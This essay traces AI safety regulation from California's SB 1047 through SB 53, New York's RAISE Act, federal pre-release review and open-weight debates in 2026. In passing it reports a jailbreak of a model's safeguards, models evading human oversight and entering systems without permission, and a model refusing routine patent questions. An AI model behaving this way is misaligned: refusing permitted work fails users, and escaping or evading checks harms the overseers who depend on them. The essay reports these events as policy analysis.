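Critics also called the shutdown duty a ban on open-weight models, because developers cannot shut down copies on other people's computers. Andreessen Horowitz had correctly noted that the July wording did not clearly limit the duty to models still under the developer's control, but the final text did. In *Dear Fei-Fei*, Marcus told Li that the duty no longer applied to open models once they had left the developer's control.

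The rule on release was a greater problem for open-weight developers. A developer's safety plan had to cover changes that users might make to a model, such as removing its refusals, as Gade and colleagues had done with Llama 2. The developer would therefore have needed good reason to believe the model was safe even without its refusals.

SB 1047's drafting left some doubt about whether a developer would be responsible for harm done with an altered copy of its model. Read literally, the definition of a "derivative" included a fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning had cost more than $10 million, which would exclude the cheapest and most likely alterations. But a court could still have found that the original model had materially enabled the harm.

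SB 1047 would have allowed companies to publish most models, including every one available in 2024. But if a model could really help someone make a biological weapon, the bill would probably have prevented the release of its weights while still permitting a well-guarded API. Lofgren and Eshoo were right that this gave developers of the most capable models a reason to keep them closed. That disadvantages researchers and competitors, but it is hard to avoid in any rule that accounts for the fact that published weights can't be recalled. Stanford Law School's *Is a “Rogue AI” Catastrophe Coming?* quoted the law professor Mark Lemley, who thought compliance would remain a significant burden for open-source developers even after the amendments.

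On 30 July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the US Commerce Department, published the report on open weights that Biden had ordered. The agency assessed marginal risk, meaning how much danger published weights add beyond closed models and older sources such as search engines. It found that published weights let small companies, researchers and people with private data use AI without depending on a large provider, but also made it easier to produce abuse images and might one day help with weapons or cyberattacks. It concluded that the evidence did not justify restrictions at that time, but did not rule them out for later models.

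The department therefore recommended that the government collect evidence about dangerous capabilities, decide in advance which signs would be alarming, and be ready to restrict access if they appeared. This is a more demanding form of waiting for evidence than Thierer's, because he leaves critics to prove their case, whereas the department wanted the government to pay for some of the research. However, if officials discover a dangerous capability after a model's weights have been published, it is too late to withhold them.

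### Why opponents treated it as a permit

Some critics were still arguing against the first draft, with its certificates and new agency. But the technology trade association NetChoice and its allies acknowledged the amendments in their *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024) and still opposed the bill. Their main complaint was that it "regulates model development instead of misuse".

Andreessen Horowitz wrote that American software companies had been free to research, develop and publish with little regulation until a product reached the public, and that SB 1047 "crosses that rubicon". The firm was right that duties before training were new. They burdened permissionless innovation even though they gave no one a veto, because that norm also includes the principle that rules should follow proven harm.

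A vague duty can also work somewhat like a permit requirement. If a company does not know what a court will consider an unreasonable risk, its lawyers may advise it to delay or cancel a release, and Ng expected some developers to do so. A licence would at least give them a definite answer. This is a good argument for clearer rules, but a weaker argument against the duty itself than critics wanted, since companies already face lawsuits over unreasonable behaviour when they sell almost anything else.

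The more principled opponents thought existing law was enough. *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson's later defence of this view, argues that general rules on fraud, injury and contracts can handle new technology, and that early statutes tend to protect established companies. A good reply in Anthropic's July letter is that developers can train an AI model to refuse harmful requests, so they have more responsibility to try to prevent misuse than a laptop maker, which cannot stop a terrorist from using its machine and which courts rightly do not blame for an attack. SB 1047 made that responsibility explicit before a catastrophe, whereas under general law a court might have to work it out afterwards.

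### Polls and the veto

Most polls on the bill came from groups with a position on it. The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, which favours regulation, polled Californians three times and found support rising from 59 per cent in July 2024 to 65 and then 70 per cent in August. The Economic Security Project, whose Californian branch co-sponsored the bill, paid for a national YouGov poll in which 78 per cent of voters supported it. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, found 28 per cent in favour and 46 per cent against.

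In its question, the Chamber told people that the bill would create an agency to determine how companies could develop AI models, and that small start-ups could face fines of tens of millions of dollars, though neither was true of the final bill. Supporters emphasised safety tests and catastrophes in their questions. The results suggest that voters liked the idea of testing, but probably few knew enough about the bill to have a firm opinion of it.

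The Assembly passed the final version by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, gave two main reasons:

1. The bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, though smaller, specialised ones might prove equally dangerous. It could therefore give the public "a false sense of security".
2. It ignored how people used a model. A large model would face strict standards even for basic tasks, whether or not anyone used it in a risky setting or with sensitive data.

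Newsom's first reason for the veto gained support within three months, when DeepSeek released V3, a strong model that fell far below the bill's computing threshold. But a narrow law is not necessarily worse than none, and Newsom did not propose to cover small models as well. His second reason was the familiar argument for regulating uses of AI, an approach that works poorly against anonymous misuse.

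Newsom wrote in his message that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur" and that California might need its own law if Congress did nothing, so he did not adopt the campaign's general philosophy. He wanted more evidence first and asked a group of experts, including Li, to advise him. He also noted that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California. The state's economic interest clearly mattered to him, though it is unclear from the message how much.

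### SB 53

The experts published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. It recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies could manage risks in their own way but would have to disclose more. Li led the work with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley. Wiener used the report to write a new bill, SB 53. Anthropic endorsed this one, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto.

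SB 53 applies to models above 10²⁶ operations, now including the computing used for later fine-tuning. Its heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* sets out what they must do:

- They publish a yearly framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, including the risk from models they use only inside the company.
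- Before releasing a new frontier model, they publish a report on its intended uses, the results of their risk assessments and any part outsiders played in them. Smaller frontier developers must publish a shorter report.
- They tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone may be about to die or suffer serious injury.
- They protect employees who report catastrophic risks.

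SB 53 omits SB 1047's shutdown requirement, pre-training requirements, annual audits and ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk. The maximum penalty fell to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 per cent of revenue for the smallest company in the law's group of large developers. Legislators adopted the disclosure half of Anthropic's 2024 proposal but not the half on liability for a catastrophe. Under SB 53, a developer that honestly published an alarming test result could legally release the model the same day.

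Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argued that the state has no systematic way to check whether companies keep their promises and would have to rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Newsom himself said the law "does a little, not enough".

The first public dispute came in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, without safeguards that the company's own framework required for models with strong hacking abilities. OpenAI said the group had misread the framework but admitted that the wording was ambiguous. A company that writes its own rules can easily make them ambiguous enough to allow this defense. Without the law, however, OpenAI would have had no legal duty to follow its framework.

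A year later, Carnegie published *Trust but Verify* (2026), a long guide by Scott Singer and colleagues to making SB 53 work. They defend disclosure on the grounds that legislating too early may entrench bad rules, while legislating too late may leave people unprotected. SB 53 is supposed to produce the evidence for better laws. By the time the guide came out, risks that had been hypothetical when the law passed had been documented, such as models that found and exploited unknown software flaws or got into databases without permission.

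Singer and colleagues were still asking how detailed the frameworks should be, which companies the law should cover and how officials should sort incident reports. They wanted California to get better at evaluating models and to make sure it received enough information about serious incidents. The "verify" half of the policy was therefore unfinished. Several contributors knew the law well but were not disinterested: Cuéllar had since joined Anthropic, one adviser had joined OpenAI, and one of the writers now worked for the office that receives the incident reports.

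### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature had passed a stricter bill in June 2025. The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, sponsored by Assembly member Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, kept SB 1047's ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Technology companies lobbied against it, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after the sponsors agreed to rewrite it to resemble SB 53.

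| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act as first passed | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main test for who is covered, besides computing used | $100 million to train the model | $500 million in revenue | $100 million spent on computing | $500 million in revenue |
| Bans release at unreasonable risk | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Time to report an incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency | 72 hours | 72 hours |
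| Maximum penalty | 10%, then 30%, of training computing cost | $1 million | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The amended act takes effect in January 2027 and creates an office in New York's financial regulator to oversee developers. It provides for somewhat more supervision than SB 53, but no official can refuse permission for a release. Singer and colleagues noted that Illinois had also followed California's model. In two years, state legislators moved from trying to set a minimum standard for release to requiring companies to explain their own standards.

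### Washington against state laws

The federal government meanwhile tried to stop states from regulating AI. Three days after revoking Biden's order in January 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, directing officials to remove policies that obstructed American leadership in AI and to write a national plan. The resulting AI Action Plan, published in July, called for a "try-first" culture in American industry. It left the choice between open and closed release to developers, and encouraged open-weight models partly so that other countries would build on American technology instead of Chinese. It also recommended that federal agencies consider a state's AI rules when deciding where to spend money.

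The plan did, however, ask the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to work with developers to evaluate frontier models for national security risks. In 2026 the administration went further with Executive Order 14409, which addressed federal review of models before release.

In May 2025, House Republicans passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI-specific laws for ten years. *California is trying to regulate its AI giants — again* reported that OpenAI was among the companies in favour of the ban. Thierer had proposed such a "learning period" the year before, arguing that dozens of conflicting state laws would overload developers with paperwork before anyone knew which rules were needed.

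Congress was not offering a single national law, although a single national market is a good reason for one. The moratorium also went beyond permissionless innovation as Thierer usually defined it. States could still have applied their general laws on fraud or injury, but could not have enforced most new rules written for AI, even in response to proven harm. Opponents included Democratic and Republican state officials, child-safety groups and musicians who wanted protection from imitation. Senators tried to save the measure by tying it to broadband subsidies and then shortening it to five years. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

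Supporters failed to attach a similar measure to a defence bill that autumn. On 11 December, Trump signed an order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In the order, he also told the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state laws and threatened to withhold some broadband funds from states that had them. He asked for federal legislation to override such laws, with exceptions for matters such as child safety. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so SB 53 remained in force.

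### Political spending

After the moratorium failed, the industry spent heavily on elections. In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and other investors launched Leading the Future, a political committee with more than $100 million in commitments. It aimed to support candidates who favoured light national rules over state ones, and it chose Bores as its first target when he ran for Congress. Meta set up its own committees for state elections, including one in California, and planned to spend tens of millions of dollars.

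Supporters of regulation also organised. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress who led Americans for Responsible Innovation, helped found a rival network called Public First. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to the network's campaign group. Anthropic said it wanted rules on the most powerful models, including its own. Its competitors suspected that it wanted rules it already knew how to follow, much as LeCun had in 2023.

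## Federal review of models before release, 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding flaws in software and working out how to exploit them, and declined to sell it to the public. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave access to selected organisations, including large technology companies and banks, so that they could repair their systems before attackers had anything similar. O'Brien (2026) reports in *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* that Anthropic had added another 150 organisations by 2 June.

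No law required Anthropic to hold Mythos back. The decision resembled OpenAI's with GPT-2, but the case for delay was stronger because a bank that learns of a flaw in its software can usually repair it. No similar fix existed for the fluent fake news that GPT-2 might produce. The comparison with coordinated disclosure, which EFF had dismissed in 2019, was therefore reasonable for Mythos.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, the outgoing chair of the Federal Reserve, soon called Wall Street's chief executives to an urgent meeting about the risks. Anthropic was then in a legal fight with the administration over a Pentagon contract, which complicated the events that followed.

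The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, describes older agreements that gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's major new models before and after release. The agreements did not provide for publishing the results and did not cover other leading developers. Early in 2026 the Commerce Department announced that frontier laboratories had agreed to let NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test their models before release. This review was voluntary, like the one OpenAI had tried with its university partners in 2019, but a government body carried it out.

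### The order that Trump called off

By May the White House had drafted an executive order to extend these agreements into a coordinated process. The White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to a signing ceremony on the afternoon of 21 May, then cancelled it about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already flying to Washington. *AI Governance by Phone Call*, by the legal scholars Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), describes the episode and the contents of a leaked draft.

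Under the draft, a developer could ask the government whether its model was a "covered frontier model", meaning one with advanced hacking abilities. The developer could then let officials and "trusted partners" use the model during a 90-day window before release to find and repair vulnerabilities. The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, would run secret tests to set the threshold. Participation was voluntary, and the drafters had added a sentence denying that they were creating a licence.

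Frazier and Rozenshtein attribute the cancellation to a few last-minute calls and name one caller, David Sacks, who had been the White House's chief adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. Sacks reportedly relayed the industry's fear that a voluntary system could become de facto licensing, slow American development and let China take the lead. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and did not want to endanger America's lead. An unnamed source said that the president "just hates regulation".

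The fear was reasonable despite the disclaimer. A voluntary review tells officials which models are coming and when, so they can ask for a delay. A company that refuses may worry about its government contracts or taking all the blame if something goes wrong. Congress can also use a voluntary programme as the template for a compulsory one, as Frazier and Rozenshtein conceded.

The 90-day window also raised a practical problem. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, pointed out that developers had recently released six models in three months. If they submitted models at that rate and each review took the full 90 days, the government would have about six models to examine at once, compared with two if reviews took 30 days. Frazier and Rozenshtein doubted that CAISI had the staff and equipment for 90-day reviews. They also thought that officials who helped choose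 the trusted partners could favour some companies and leave others less prepared for attacks.

Frazier and Rozenshtein supported the draft order anyway, because cancelling it would not keep the government out of AI. Officials would still get access to models through back channels and settle the terms case by case. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, had called this "opaque and essentially lawless". On 26 May, Frazier and Rozenshtein warned that when a released model eventually caused an emergency, a White House under pressure would improvise something harsher than the draft, and within three weeks the government was improvising.

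The president's supporters disagreed about the order. Bessent's faction reportedly wanted Trump to sign it. A few days before the ceremony, Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and more than 60 other figures from the president's movement had asked for mandatory testing, which went well beyond the draft.

### What Executive Order 14409 provides

Trump signed a version of the order on 2 June, without a ceremony. Most of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) concerns the government's own defences. Agencies must secure their networks and hire more security specialists, and the Treasury must set up a clearing house in which officials and companies coordinate the repair of software flaws. Section 3 deals with new models. It gave agencies 60 days to create this process:

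1. The government develops classified tests of what AI models can do in hacking and cyber defence. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, decides which models are capable enough to count as covered frontier models.
2. A developer may ask whether a model that it is still building meets the threshold.
3. The developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
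4. The developer and the government together choose the trusted partners, which get the model early to protect critical infrastructure.

In the third step, the order counts the 30 days back from the model's release to trusted partners, such as a power company, and sets no limit on how long they may have it before the public does. Press reports often misdescribe this step. O'Brien, for example, wrote that the government could vet a system for up to a month before its public release. Suppose a developer gave the government a model on 1 September and its partners on 1 October. If the partners needed six weeks to repair the flaws it found, the public would get the model in mid-November, more than ten weeks after the review began. Cutting the window from 90 days to 30 may therefore have shortened the public's wait less than it seems.

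The order sets no pass mark and no penalty for a bad result, so the process is not an evaluation gate. A developer could decline to take part, or could take part, learn that the NSA was alarmed, and release the model anyway. Even Biden's revoked Executive Order 14110 was stricter, because it required companies to report their test results.

Secrecy makes it harder for attackers to learn from hacking tests, and for developers to train a model to do well on them without making it safer. But it also gives the NSA's director a great deal of discretion. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian-leaning research group, thought the order was a step in the right direction but called this discretion a "dangerous precedent". He warned that officials could use it against companies they were fighting, such as Anthropic.

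The Congressional Research Service worried more that the review would miss risks, because developers might decline to participate, the threshold might cover too few models, or 30 days might be too short. The government would also store sensitive details of the most capable models on its own computers, which would make those computers more attractive to hackers. The order provided no new money for this work.

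Under the disclaimer in Section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing new models. The leaked draft had the same wording, so the disclaimer was not a concession to the people who stopped the first signing.

The disclaimer limits only what officials may do under section 3, although it reads like a broader promise that the government will not require permission. Section 5 preserves all powers that other laws give federal agencies and prevents anyone from enforcing the order against the government in court. A developer whose release an agency blocked under another law could not rely on section 3(c) to get the decision reversed.

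The White House described the order in the language of permissionless innovation. It wrote on social media, "We are NOT conducting oversight of all new models", and said that such overreach would chill free speech and innovation. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the order. Mark Warner of Virginia, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, also welcomed it, but complained that the administration was belatedly rebuilding something it had "hastily dismantled" in its first year.

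### Fable 5 and GPT-5.6

On 9 June Anthropic publicly released Claude Fable 5, a model in the same class as Mythos but with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Three days later the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5, Anthropic's best public model, under export-control law, and it went offline. In a column, the law firm Steptoe traced the restriction to a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. The jailbreak let users get some help with software flaws, which the safeguards should have prevented.

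Export controls govern who outside the country may receive sensitive goods and technology. The government used them against Bernstein's encryption program in the 1990s, and Eshoo suggested them for Stable Diffusion in 2022. The controls can also apply to foreigners inside the United States. A company that sells a model online cannot easily check every user's nationality, which may explain why an export rule also cut off Americans' access to Fable 5.

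The department lifted the restriction on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. The Commerce Department's AI laboratory had tested a new safety filter. Steptoe reported that Anthropic had agreed to look for security flaws of its own, report malicious use and coordinate future launches with the government. The commitment on future launches was the broadest, because it covered models that Anthropic had not yet built and that nobody had shown to be faulty. Steptoe's columnist also noted that Fable 5 had sometimes declined to answer routine patent questions because the patents covered drugs, and that it seemed even more reluctant after its return.

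At about the same time, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, the best of a three-model family, to only about 20 organisations that the White House had approved. The government did not publish the list, and other organisations had no way to apply. OpenAI complied but said it did not think "this kind of government access process should become the long-term default". Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, considered Sol a large improvement on its predecessor but still weaker than Anthropic's Mythos. If he was right, the government was holding back a model less capable than one Anthropic had already given to more than 150 organisations.

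Nobody outside the government could be sure why it had acted against Fable 5. Ball said he could not tell whether the motive was "lawfare against Anthropic in particular or extreme national-security hawkery", and called the move "simply cartoonish". The Pentagon dispute made retaliation plausible, and Londoño had warned of something similar ten days earlier. But the limits on GPT-5.6 count against that explanation, because they affected Anthropic's chief rival. A general fear of models that are good at hacking would explain both decisions, but not the haste or the secret list.

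### The argument that this was licensing

In *What Should Be Done* (2026), a 26 June post carried by the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), Ball argued that the government had created a licensing system without passing a law. In his view, the testing set up by the executive order was voluntary in name only and was really an involuntary system of prior approval, as the treatment of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 had confirmed. His main complaint was that nobody knew the requirements. He thought even the administration could not say which safeguards would make it comfortable with the broad release of a model as capable as Mythos. Ball later moved to OpenAI, one of the two companies whose models he was writing about.

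Ball objected to a review with unknown standards and an open-ended delay, not to early review itself. He and Frazier had earlier proposed a short period in which the government could try out a new model before release. His objection was partly based on how AI companies earn their money. In a passage that Willison (2026) quoted, he explained that a laboratory spends an enormous amount on training a frontier model and recovers much of it in the few months after release, before competitors catch up and prices fall.

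Fable 5 was offline for 19 days. If its most profitable period lasts four months, Anthropic lost nearly a sixth of it. Ball also pointed out that investors were paying for data centres on the assumption that American companies could sell AI to almost the whole world. Nobody would spend $100 billion on a data centre to serve the hundred or so companies that Washington might approve.

This argument works better against case-by-case restrictions than against review in general. If every leading developer waits 30 days, each keeps the same lead over the others, and none loses much of its profitable period. A company suffers when it has to wait and its rivals do not, which a uniform rule would prevent among American companies but not in competition with Chinese ones. The point about data centres depends on restrictions lasting, and the restriction on Fable 5 lasted less than three weeks.

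The government said that participation remained voluntary, that the order covered only a narrow class of models with advanced hacking abilities, and that it expressly disclaimed licensing. This describes the order accurately. The Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 under a different law, when the agencies still had seven weeks to design the voluntary process. Ball was therefore probably wrong to treat the order as the source of that power.

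His conclusion holds up better than his explanation. Under de facto licensing, the law requires no permit, but developers do not release models without the government's agreement. Both Anthropic and OpenAI were in that position in late June. OpenAI could in theory have refused to limit GPT-5.6, but it had just watched the government take a competitor's model off the market.

For a developer, this was in some ways worse than an actual licensing law, which normally sets out criteria and a procedure and lets a company challenge a refusal in court. Opponents of SB 1047 had complained that a vague legal duty could work like a permit requirement, but that duty was at least written down. The June restrictions had the advantage that the government could drop them more quickly than a statute, but Mowshowitz still objected to "ad hoc opaque politicized decisions" about who could use the best models.

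### The August framework

Agencies had until 1 August to finish the voluntary process under section 3. On 3 August, a White House official confirmed that the framework was final and that the administration would discuss it with companies the next day, but gave no details, CBS News reported in *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Five weeks later, CBS News found that the White House still had not published it.

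The arrangement was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026) called it a new "de facto AI model licensing system" in *The Many Open Questions*. Outsiders did not know which models it covered, who had been able to read it, or whether it stopped American companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters to countries such as Britain, whose government has its own institute for testing new models.

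Any reasons for classifying the tests do not justify keeping the procedure secret. A start-up training its first large model needs to know whether the framework might apply to it, and the companies at the August meeting were better placed to find out. Critics of licensing had warned in 2023 that established companies would gain from rules they helped shape. An unpublished framework carries the same risk and makes it harder for outsiders to notice. California, meanwhile, was requiring large developers to publish their safety frameworks every year.

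### The Senate and the White House accord

Some senators wanted to replace these arrangements with a law. In July Senator Warner compared mandatory testing before release to the safety standards for drugs and cars. He said the country could not rely on "the goodwill of some of these tech CEOs" (Senator Warner's office, 2026). He also believed that the administration was moving towards accepting mandatory tests.

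One of his bills would require developers to register frontier models and give the NSA the weights at least 21 days before putting a model on the market, according to the summary in PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026). A company that failed to comply would pay at least $100,000 for each day the model remained available. Review would be compulsory, but a duty to hand over a model and wait three weeks is not a licensing requirement. The minimum fine is also small. A company with $500 million in annual revenue, California's threshold for a large developer, takes in about $1.4 million a day, so it would lose roughly 7 per cent of its daily revenue. The minimum fine would have little effect on the biggest companies.

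In September, a group of senators from both parties was discussing a stronger law. They considered a "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026). The negotiators also wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models, and their draft would have overridden state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). The draft would have given a federal official power over a model's release, whereas SB 1047, which contained a similar duty, left that decision to the developer and any later dispute to a court.

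On 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined more than a dozen other organisations, including Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Institute for Family Studies, in a letter to the Senate's leaders. The signers cited a series of incidents that summer in which AI models had escaped human oversight, and asked for binding standards set by the government, not the companies. They opposed trading away strong state laws for weaker federal ones. They also wanted mandatory independent evaluations before companies deployed a model "both internally and externally". Executive Order 14409 does not cover a company's private use of its own model, which Anderljung and colleagues had identified as a danger in 2023.

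The talks stalled on 29 September. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the senators might fail even to introduce a bill before the November elections. The same day, Warner sought unanimous consent for his own bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026. His news release, which Targeted News Service reproduced in *On Senate Floor, Warner Discusses Urgent Need to Pass AI Security Legislation* (2026), named Brian Schatz of Hawaii and Andy Kim of New Jersey as the Democrats who joined him.

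Unanimous consent fails if a single senator objects, and Warner's office said Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, did so, according to *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026). Without a vote, the result is little evidence of how many senators would have voted for mandatory review. But it delayed the question, since Warner expected Congress to stay away from Washington until after the elections.

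At the White House that Tuesday, Trump and six companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) signed a voluntary accord. It covered internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

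The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Reuters' *Trump administration officials meet with signers of AI accord* (2026) gave the terms, which the White House had published that evening:

- By 31 December 2026, each company forms an internal team and hires an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models.
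- By the same date, it announces how it will introduce controls to detect models getting into computer systems in unexpected ways.
- By 31 January 2027, it has minimum internal standards for those controls.
- Also by 31 January, it "will aim" to have an independent committee of its board meet to review compliance.

The Next Web's *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* (2026) pointed out that the promises remained voluntary and that no deadline required the auditors to finish their work. The deadlines also do not make a release depend on an auditor's findings. The accord nevertheless brought back a measure that Californian legislators had dropped, since SB 1047 would have required annual audits and SB 53 does not. An auditor inside the company may also notice problems that a 30-day test of a finished model would miss, such as misbehaviour while engineers use the model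 for their own work. The value of the audits depends largely on whether auditors can report bad findings to anyone outside the company paying them.

### Anthropic's delays

Anthropic had already slowed down without a government order. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2" that the company had postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment (how reliably a model behaves as its developers intend). It would also delay the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in its research on making AI more capable. Amodei said that no incident had prompted these steps.

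Permissionless innovation allows a company to restrain itself, as OpenAI did with GPT-2, but Amodei's decision is harder to classify. Anthropic had already lost a model to a government order that year and had promised to coordinate its launches with officials, so it had reasons for caution beyond its own judgement of the risk. Better filters would make another order like June's less likely. But Anthropic had withheld Mythos Preview in April, before any of this happened, and it did not need to delay training to satisfy the Commerce Department about a release.

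The delay in training also had the same problem that had weakened OpenAI's restraint in 2019, because competitors could carry on. The pause in releases could achieve more, at least against misuse of Anthropic's own models, because customers cannot misuse a model they do not have. Anthropic will also lose part of the profitable period that Ball described if competitors release their models in the meantime.

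### What survived of the norm

The language of permissionless innovation changed little through 2026. Trump rejected "overly burdensome regulation" in the first lines of Executive Order 14409 and disclaimed licensing in the third section. The framework and the accord were both voluntary. Officials kept repeating this language, which suggests they believed at least some of it, and it had some practical effect. The review window shrank, Congress passed no mandate, and developers could still legally refuse to join the scheme.

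Most of the industry could still release models without permission, but developers of the few models that worried the NSA and the Commerce Department could not. This most weakened the principle that no gatekeeper may stop a builder. In June, officials decided whether the public could have two of the leading American models, and for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 they also approved the customers. The 20 or so organisations on the White House's list could build products with GPT-5.6 while their competitors could not, so businesses that depended on the model now needed permission too.

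The government also no longer waited for harm before acting. It restricted Fable 5 because of what a user could get the model to do, not because someone had used it in an attack. This reasoning was precautionary, although the administration rejected the precautionary principle. Thierer's theory might have allowed the restriction if officials had shown that serious harm was likely and immediate. His rule placed the burden of proof on them, and they published no such case.

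Releasing early and fixing later fared better. Anthropic released a model, someone found a fault, Anthropic added a filter, and the model went back on sale within three weeks. This resembles the process Raymond described, except that an official ordered the withdrawal. Anthropic could withdraw and fix the model only because it kept the weights on its own servers. A developer that publishes its weights could not have complied in the same way.

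By December, the government had shown that it could stop a release under laws written for other purposes, but had not explained when it would do so again. A company with a model close to Mythos in capability did not need a permit to launch it, but would have taken a large commercial risk by launching without asking the government first.

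## The dispute over downloadable models, 2026

The June restrictions worked because Anthropic and OpenAI ran their models on their own servers and could cut customers off when officials asked. Developers give up that power when they publish a model's weights. If the model has dangerous capabilities, the risk of misuse is then "persistent and irreversible", according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the British government's AI Security Institute. A reviewer who finds a danger after publication can do little except warn people.

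National borders make review harder still. By 2026 the best open-weight models came from Chinese companies. The US government could forbid American firms to use a Chinese model, but criminals would ignore the ban, and the government could not make the developer delay release for review.

### How far behind the open models were

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the researcher and author Sebastian Raschka (2026) compared open and closed models on a general index of ability. For each open model, he looked for the first day a publicly available closed model had scored as well. On 3 December, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from China's Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177. AISI has tested hacking ability, and the research group Epoch AI lists its measurements of both hacking and general ability in *Open-weight models*.

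| Measured by | Date | Ability | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General | 3 months (6 for the best American model) |

AISI and Epoch used different tests, so their figures do not show that the hacking gap widened between July and October. The gap AISI measured had narrowed from a range of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. In Epoch's October ranking, the leading open model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160, while the best closed models scored 171. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, placed GLM-5.3 between GPT-5.4, released in March, and GPT-5.5, released in April. They cautioned that some scores came from only a few tests. Companies may also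 have reached these levels earlier with models they kept private.

AISI treats the gap as time for defenders to prepare. Early access for trusted partners under Executive Order 14409 serves the same purpose, but only while open models are behind.

### Nvidia's letter

On 16 July 2026 Moonshot launched Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, and promised to publish the weights by 27 July. Four days after the launch, news reports said the Trump administration was reviving a plan to ban Chinese models. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government could also impose sanctions on foreign developers for "theft". He meant distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's output, as the Stanford team had done with Alpaca. Officials suspected Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable 5, although Fable 5 had been on sale for only about 18 days in all before K3 appeared.

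On 24 July Nvidia published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), with 25 signatories, including Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Palantir, Hugging Face, Mistral, Mozilla and Andreessen Horowitz. Google and OpenAI signed over the weekend, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatories by 2 August, including Amazon, and credited Microsoft with steering the letter. Anthropic was the only leading American laboratory that declined to sign.

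The signers acknowledged that a developer loses control of weights after release and that altered versions are hard to trace. But they argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', that outsiders find faults a company misses, and that a few closed models would be "single points of failure". EFF had made the first of these arguments about GPT-2 in 2019, and Mozilla's signatories and Howard had made the other two in 2023. The signers also wanted protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms" and no "premature restrictions", which is close to Thierer's rule about the burden of proof.

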